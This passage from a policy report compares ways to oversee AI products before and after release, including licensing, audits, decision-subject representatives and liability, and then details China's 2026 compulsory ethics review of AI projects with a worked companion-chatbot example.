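Medical boards also make little use of precedent in the legal sense. They rarely publish their decisions, and no board has to follow another's. Boards can also disagree about the same study, as the experiment with 43 veterans' clinics showed. A precedent system for AI would need published reasons and a way to appeal, or each board would set its own precedents and developers would have to deal with all of them.

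Medical devices offer a closer test. Since 1976, the FDA has judged many new devices by comparison with older ones, and a manufacturer can often avoid a clinical trial by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that this framework has barely changed in fifty years and no longer fits what it regulates, because pathways meant for catheters and leg braces are now used for neural networks with billions of parameters.

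Relying on precedents can also lead to repeated mistakes. In 1999 Boston Scientific recalled a mesh sling for incontinence because of complications. By then the FDA had cleared another company's sling, partly by comparing it with Boston Scientific's, and that sling stayed on sale. In the housing example, if the board's first ruling underrated the danger, every later ruling that relied on it would be wrong.

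Precedent works well when a product differs only slightly from earlier ones, but badly when the product is new in a way that matters to the ruling, so the claim that precedent keeps pace with technology is too strong. Boards could reduce this problem by giving each ruling an expiry date and reopening it when field data contradict it. This would require continuous monitoring of applications after release.

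Another way to save time is to match the review to the project. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose this for AI in health care, with the strictness of oversight depending on how mature a project is and how much it could affect people. A silent run of a sepsis model would then get a lighter review than a trial in which doctors act on its alerts. This plan is more modest than relying on precedent, and an existing hospital committee could adopt it more easily, but it does not settle who would review products used outside hospitals.

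### Licensing on the model of the FDA

Licensing gives an outside body more power than any other arrangement discussed here. A public agency decides before release whether a company may sell its product, and it can withdraw approval later. The company has to supply the evidence, usually from trials.

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency for the most capable models. The AI researcher Gary Marcus asked for something like the FDA to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployments. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined the idea through a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. Merlin Stein, who worked on it, stressed in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* that the FDA requires more tests and more monitoring for riskier and more novel products. Developers deal directly with the agency throughout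 the process.

An agency needs to know what a product is for before it can judge whether the product works. A drug company applies to sell a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose. A general-purpose model has no such specific use, since the same model may draft a tenant's letter and plan a holiday. Licensing suits a single AI application better. For example, a company could apply to sell a chatbot for housing advice and submit a trial of whether tenants who use it meet their deadlines.

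Such evidence is expensive. A trial able to detect a small drop in homelessness duties could need about 12,000 tenants. A large company might be able to pay for that when a charity with a better chatbot could not. In Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Amanda Craig Deckard, a policy director at Microsoft, points out that small businesses cannot test as thoroughly as large ones. She recommends standard testing methods so that smaller firms don't have to invent their own. The problem is real, though Microsoft is not neutral, because it would have to obtain licences itself.

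Craig Deckard also reports that, according to experts on drug regulation, companies and regulators put most of their effort into the decision before sale because a drug's commercial success depends on it, and companies do not always do the follow-up studies they are supposed to do. This would be a serious problem for AI, because models change after approval and some harms appear only at scale. An AI licence might work better if it expired after a year unless the company had supplied the required follow-up data.

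### Independent auditors and evaluators

Auditors are cheaper than a new agency and can start work under existing law. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits from assurance. They use *audit* for work that usually examines a system's outputs after deployment to look for violations. *Assurance*, a term they borrow from accounting, also examines how an organisation built the system. It can begin during development and aims to improve the product.

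Their method starts by setting out who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it. The assessors interview everyone involved, including managers, developers, users and people in affected communities. They score the answers, data and test results against a list of good practices, then write a report with recommendations.

The team tried this method on a large company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found specific problems in both. It also interviewed six experienced practitioners about the method. However, the team was testing its own method and did not try to show that organisations with better scores do less harm. The team calls its evidence early and says longer and larger studies are necessary.

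An auditor's report can stop a release only if the client, a buyer or a regulator acts on it. The client usually pays the auditor, so an auditor known for harsh reports may lose business. Accreditation for AI auditors is still at an early stage, and auditors may not get access to the data they need.

New York City made audits compulsory for automated hiring tools in 2023. Before an employer uses one, an independent auditor must have checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. Many employers may not publish at all. Researchers who looked for reports from 391 employers found 18. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, a decision the law largely leaves to employers.

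Audits could have more force if a city made them a condition of purchase. The city could choose the auditor, charge the supplier for the audit and refuse to pay for a chatbot that fails. Singapore has tried a pilot that pairs organisations using AI applications with specialist testers. Craig Deckard praises the pilot for examining an application's effects where people use it, since most testing so far has concentrated on the underlying models.

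### Representatives of people subject to AI decisions

Licensing agencies and auditors both rely on experts, who may never have applied for help such as a housing voucher. In *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, Anna Lenhart proposes adding people with such experience. Her model is the FDA's Patient Representative Program. The agency began to recruit and train patients as advisers after AIDS patients demanded a say in research on their disease. The patients advise on trial design, the outcomes trials measure, the balance of risks and benefits, and product labels.

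Lenhart suggests trying this when the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, chooses AI systems for consequential decisions, and when NIST writes standards. Representatives would help with both. Congress could also include them in new AI laws.

Statistics alone cannot settle what fairness means. When Amsterdam's measures of bias conflicted, the city chose to spread needless investigations evenly. Benefit recipients might have chosen differently, perhaps because two investigations in a year are much worse than one. They would know this from experience, but error rates do not show it.

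The representatives would have the most influence early, while an agency is still deciding what to buy and how to test it, but they would not make the final decision. The General Services Administration could follow their advice and refuse to buy a system, but a private landlord could still use the same system to screen tenants. The proposal covers systems that serve as a basis for decisions, so a chatbot that only gives advice might fall outside it.

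Lenhart acknowledges the danger of "participation washing", in which officials invite people to speak and then ignore them. Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop its project, and the city went ahead. An agency could guard against this by publishing the representatives' advice and committing to explain any disagreement in writing. Selecting representatives is also difficult, because someone who can spend days reading procurement documents may not resemble the average tenant facing eviction, even if the agency pays for their time.

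### Liability after harm

A company could also release its application without prior approval and pay for any harm it causes. A judge or jury would then decide the case using evidence of what happened to a particular person. This avoids delaying useful products because of a forecast that may be wrong. The court can award compensation and sometimes order the company to stop doing something, but by then the application has usually been in use for a long time.

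In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied ordinary law to a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, which had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The mistake was easy to prove because he had kept a screenshot and the correct policy was on the airline's website.

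Most victims of an AI application have a harder task. A job applicant rejected by a biased program learns only that she was rejected. A tenant who waits longer because a chatbot has filled the office with letters may not know that the chatbot exists. Even if she does, she would have to show that it caused her delay.

This also weakens the incentive to be careful. If an application causes harm worth *H*, and victims recover their losses in a share *p* of cases, the company expects to pay

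expected payment = p × H

Suppose a chatbot's mistakes cost 100 tenants £5,000 each, £500,000 in total, but only five of them sue and win. The company pays £25,000, so it has no financial reason to spend £50,000 on a test that would have prevented all the harm.

Lawmakers can raise *p* by making cases easier to prove. The European Union's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and in some difficult cases they will be able to presume that a product was defective. But the rules cover only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a tenant who missed a benefit because of bad advice would have to rely on other laws.

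Liability works best alongside tests before release. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep good records of its tests, and an insurer may ask to see them before covering an application. Liability is least effective for small losses spread over many people, which a test with a few hundred participants is also likely to miss.

### How the arrangements compare

The ratings in the table are judgements based on how each arrangement works now or would work as proposed. China has made ethics review compulsory for some AI projects, and its system combines features of several of these arrangements.

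| Arrangement | Independence from the developer | Expertise | Speed | Coverage of third parties | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's panel | Partial, since members review colleagues and the funder settles disputes | Broad, from several disciplines | One to two weeks | Strong, its main purpose | None required |
| Company boards | Low | High on the product, often weaker on affected communities | Usually fast | Depends on the company's own rules | Good access to data, but outsiders cannot check |
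| Boards using precedent | Depends on who appoints and pays them | High if they recruit well | Slow for new kinds of product, faster for familiar ones | Strong, including whole populations | Essential for correcting old rulings |
| Licensing agency | High in law, though companies may lobby it | High, but needs many specialist staff | Slow, often months or years | Only if the agency asks for evidence on them | Can be compulsory, but companies may neglect it |
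| Independent auditors | Moderate if the developer pays, higher if a buyer does | Varies, with no settled qualification | Probably weeks or months | Depends on the contract or law | Only if someone orders another audit |
| Representatives | High, but they depend on the agency they advise | Direct experience of decisions, with training on AI | Follows the purchasing timetable | Strong for people judged by a system, weaker for others | Only if the agency keeps consulting them |
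| Liability | High | Courts rely on expert witnesses | No delay before release, often years afterwards | Possible, if victims can prove the cause | Depends on victims noticing and suing |

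## China's compulsory ethics review of AI projects

China requires an ethics review before certain AI projects begin, regardless of who funds them. In the United States, a company can usually avoid review by using its own money. In China, the company's own ethics committee normally conducts the review, and three kinds of project also need approval from outside experts.

### From the life sciences to AI

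Ethics review in China used to concentrate on the life sciences and medicine. The government has been widening it since 2019, but its early documents gave little practical direction, according to the lawyers Gu, You and colleagues (2023) in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*. In 2022, the central offices of the Communist Party and the government issued one of these documents, a set of policy opinions that also called for a national society for the ethics of science and technology. The society opened in Shanghai in November 2026, as Wen and Fan (2026) reported in *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*. Their list of ethical problems begins with He Jiankui's gene-edited babies.

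In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies, one of them military, issued detailed trial measures for all of science and technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures cover research on people and animals, and projects that involve neither but may endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. They can therefore apply to an AI project with no human participants. An appendix lists seven kinds of research that need a second review. Four are biological or medical, such as altering the genes of human embryos, and three concern AI.

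Separate draft rules for AI came out in August 2025. CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, includes respect for intellectual property among the principles. The final version drops that principle and adds the protection of privacy. Ten government departments, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, signed the final rules on 20 March 2026 and released them on 2 April, according to GMT8 Press' *Ethics requirements should be integrated throughout the entire process*. The rules took effect immediately. "Trial" in the title means that they are provisional, but they are still compulsory.

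### The first review

The newsletter Geopolitechs published an unofficial translation of the final rules in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The rules apply to AI research, development and other activities in China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They cover universities, hospitals and companies.

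The new rules refer back to the 2023 measures, which require an organisation to set up a committee only if its AI research touches on "sensitive" ethical areas. Neither text defines "sensitive". Geopolitechs comments that every organisation developing AI must set up a committee, which is broader than the actual requirement. An organisation without a suitable committee can hire a *service centre*, a review office that local authorities or ministries may set up and must supervise. A developer who works alone must use one.

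A committee has at least seven members, including experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. Some must come from other organisations, but the rules do not set a number. The employer must fund the committee and make sure it can work independently.

The project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. The plan describes the algorithm, the data sources, the testing methods, and the expected uses and users. The risk assessment must cover both the research and the expected use of the AI application, and include plans for monitoring and emergencies. If the project studies people, the committee also checks the consent forms and how the team will recruit and compensate participants.

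The committee then considers six subjects:

- **Human wellbeing:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system prevent bias, discrimination and exploitation.
- **Control:** whether the system copes with unusual conditions, and whether users can intervene in it.
- **Transparency:** whether the developer reasonably discloses the system's purpose, workings and risks.
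- **Accountability:** whether logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage.
- **Privacy:** whether the developer protects personal data well enough.

The criteria do not mention electricity, water or emissions, although harm to the environment can bring a project under review in the first place.

A committee can approve a project, approve it after changes or reject it. Approval takes two-thirds of the members present, or four votes at the smallest permitted meeting of five. If the committee rejects a project, it must give reasons, and the applicant then has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it decides again within seven working days.

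| Procedure | Who reviews | Normal time limit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | At least five committee members at a meeting | 30 days | At least every 12 months |
| Simplified | Two or more members | 30 days | The committee decides how often |
| With expert review | The committee, then an outside panel | 30 days each | At least every six months |
| Emergency | The committee, and the panel if the project needs one | 72 hours in all, with 36 for the committee if a panel follows | Closer than usual |

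The simplified procedure covers projects no riskier than daily life, small changes to an approved plan, and routine follow-up. If the reviewers disagree, have doubts or want to reject the project, it goes to a full meeting. Emergency review is for events such as an epidemic, and the 2023 measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse for lower standards.

After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks, and the committee can suspend or end the project. The 2026 rules contain no penalties of their own, so authorities have to use existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity, personal data and scientific progress. Under the 2023 measures, violations include forging an approval, starting without one and going beyond what the committee approved. The organisation investigates its own staff first, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation itself or its head is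 under suspicion.

### The second review

Three kinds of AI development need the outside panel's approval as well:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

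The company applies to its provincial authority after its own committee has approved the project. Large state-owned companies under the central government apply to a ministry instead. The authority appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of whom may belong to the committee that did the first review. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. A service centre may run the second review, but not for a project it has already reviewed.

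The panel judges whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. To judge reasonableness, it must consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science, which could favour a promising but risky project. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

An important exception allows a listed project to skip the panel if it already needs a government approval or registration that includes an ethics check. The exception could cover generative AI services and recommendation algorithms. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an analysis from a project that follows Chinese standards for Europe, explains that the exception is meant to avoid duplicate work. But many popular chatbots may fall under it, and how closely their social effects are examined will then depend on the other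 procedure.

SESEC also points out that the Chinese list is less formal than the EU AI Act's risk levels and has broader categories. But the list omits some uses that the EU treats as high-risk. A hiring tool, or a welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, could do serious harm without influencing public opinion or endangering anyone's health, so in China it would probably need only the first review.

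### A companion chatbot in both reviews

Suppose a Chinese company wants to build a companion chatbot that stores details of its users' lives and messages them when they seem lonely. It plans to test the chatbot on 600 adults for three months.

1. The project leader submits the plan, a consent form and a risk assessment. The assessment names emotional dependence as the main risk and explains what staff will do if a user mentions suicide.
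2. Five members of the company's committee meet. They ask whether users can switch off the unprompted messages and whether relief from loneliness justifies the risk of dependence. They approve the project on condition that the chatbot sends no more than one such message a day.
3. The committee decides whether the project is on the list. A companion chatbot can strongly affect emotions, but "human–machine integration" might mean only devices such as brain implants. If the committee reads the phrase that way, the outside experts may never see the project. Suppose it chooses the broader reading.
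4. The provincial authority appoints five experts. They notice that the plan says nothing about users who have grown attached to the chatbot when the trial ends and the company switches it off. The panel can only approve or reject, and four members vote to reject.
5. The company adds a gradual ending and offers of counselling. The committee and then the panel approve the new plan, and the company enters the project in a national register within 30 days.
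6. Four months later, the company wants to replace the underlying model. If the change is small and adds no risk, two committee members can approve it. If it changes the risks substantially, both reviews start again.

If each of the four reviews takes the full 30 days, the company waits four months, plus the time it needs to revise the plan. That is slow for a software company, but the two reviews have improved the trial.

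The reviewers have not established whether the chatbot makes people less lonely. The application must describe how the company will test its product, but the rules do not require a randomised trial or set a result that the product must achieve. They also do not require a separate decision on general release after the trial. The company could include both the trial and the release in its original plan, and reviewers would then approve the release based on a written forecast. Reviewers could insist on seeing the trial's results first, but the rules do not require them to.

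### The pilot

On 9 May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot to put the rules into practice. It started in provinces that already have national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The article also mentions algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as growing risks.

Each province was to nominate one or two cities. Between 1 June and 30 November, the cities would set up committees and service centres, review real projects and share warnings about risks. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* lists targets including more than five technical standards, a database of risk cases and at least three expert reviews by provincial authorities. The ministry would check progress monthly and reward successful regions with publicity and favourable funding.

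Three expert reviews would test the paperwork but show little about how strict the panels are. Even three approvals out of three would be consistent with a long-run rejection rate of up to 63%, since the chance of that result at that rate is 0.37³, or about 5%.

On 26 August the ministry said that several cities were carrying out reviews (Jiang, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). The ministry does not appear to have published how many projects the committees have reviewed, changed or rejected, though individual cities may have released their own figures. The rules require committees to publish their procedures but not their decisions.

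The social networking company Soul set up an AI ethics committee in June, according to The Paper's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). In July, developers presented a new version of Yijian, an AI system that helps with ethics reviews and now covers medical AI, as National Business Daily reported in *伦理审查智能体系统“一鉴”2.0发布* (2026). Neither development is evidence that a review has made an application safer.

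### Chinese assessments

Chinese experts have praised the design. In Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Wei Yiming called the AI rules an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing system. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) welcomed the 2023 measures for making clear who is responsible and introducing the second review.

*创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) surveyed 313 Chinese organisations about the ethics of science and technology in general. It found that reviews were not very effective and that risk-monitoring systems were incomplete. Companies particularly needed to improve, which is worrying because the AI rules rely heavily on them. The survey predates those rules, so it does not measure their effect.

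The medical ethicist Liu Junrong said in Zhang's *AI与伦理* (2026) that review committees vary widely in ability, and that one without the right specialist should at least hire an independent adviser. WHO found the same problem elsewhere.

Liu (2026), in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, reports that the governance scholar Jiang Xiaojuan thinks people already agree on the principles but lack concrete standards for applying them. Under the six criteria, for example, two committees could agree that a chatbot should be "fair" but disagree about whether a 3% gap in its error rates is acceptable.

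More specific guidance may help. In August a national ethics body published guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging, which Liu describes in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (2026). Under the guidelines, researchers should repeat their tests on different machines, in different hospitals and with different patient groups. Such tests could have exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. But the guidelines specify only "appropriate" accuracy, so each committee still has to decide how accurate a system must be.

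### Self-review and public order

Geopolitechs compares the Chinese system to the ongoing regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the follow-up checks and the power to stop a project, but not the initial approval, because a drug company does not appoint the body that approves its trial.

The scheme follows the medical model but fixes several faults of American review. It covers product development as well as research, regardless of who funds it. Reviewers must consider how people will use the finished product, which American boards are told not to do. The fairness criterion covers the distribution of resources and opportunities, so a committee reviewing an essay-marking tool should consider the pupils even if nobody records their names.

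The Chinese system's main weakness is that the developer chooses and pays most of the first reviewers. Google's and Microsoft's internal boards have the same problem, although a Chinese committee has a legal minimum size, some outside members and a duty to report to the government every year. The outside panel is a real check, but the company's committee decides which projects reach it.

The panel is independent of the company but not of the state. The industry ministry both leads oversight of AI ethics and promotes the AI industry. A provincial government that wants a new system for its own offices could appoint the experts who review that system.

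In addition to protecting research participants, a Chinese committee may have to protect the authorities from the public, because the rules cover risks to public order. CSET's introduction to the draft describes the reviews as confirming that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The final text does not use those words, but it keeps public order among the risks that bring a project under review, and it sends systems that can mobilise people to the second panel. These provisions could protect the public from covert persuasion like that tried by the Zurich researchers on Reddit, but they could also stop a chatbot that helps tenants organise a lawful protest against their landlord. The rules give reviewers no test for telling the two apart.

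The government could measure one of these weaknesses with data it already collects. Panels see only projects that a company's committee has approved, so every rejection means that outsiders found the first review too lenient. A rejection rate of one in 50 would suggest that self-review is fairly sound, provided the panels were strict, while at one in five the many projects that never reach a panel would deserve a closer look. Organisations must file their reports for 2026 by 31 March 2027, and the government could publish the totals without revealing any company's secrets.
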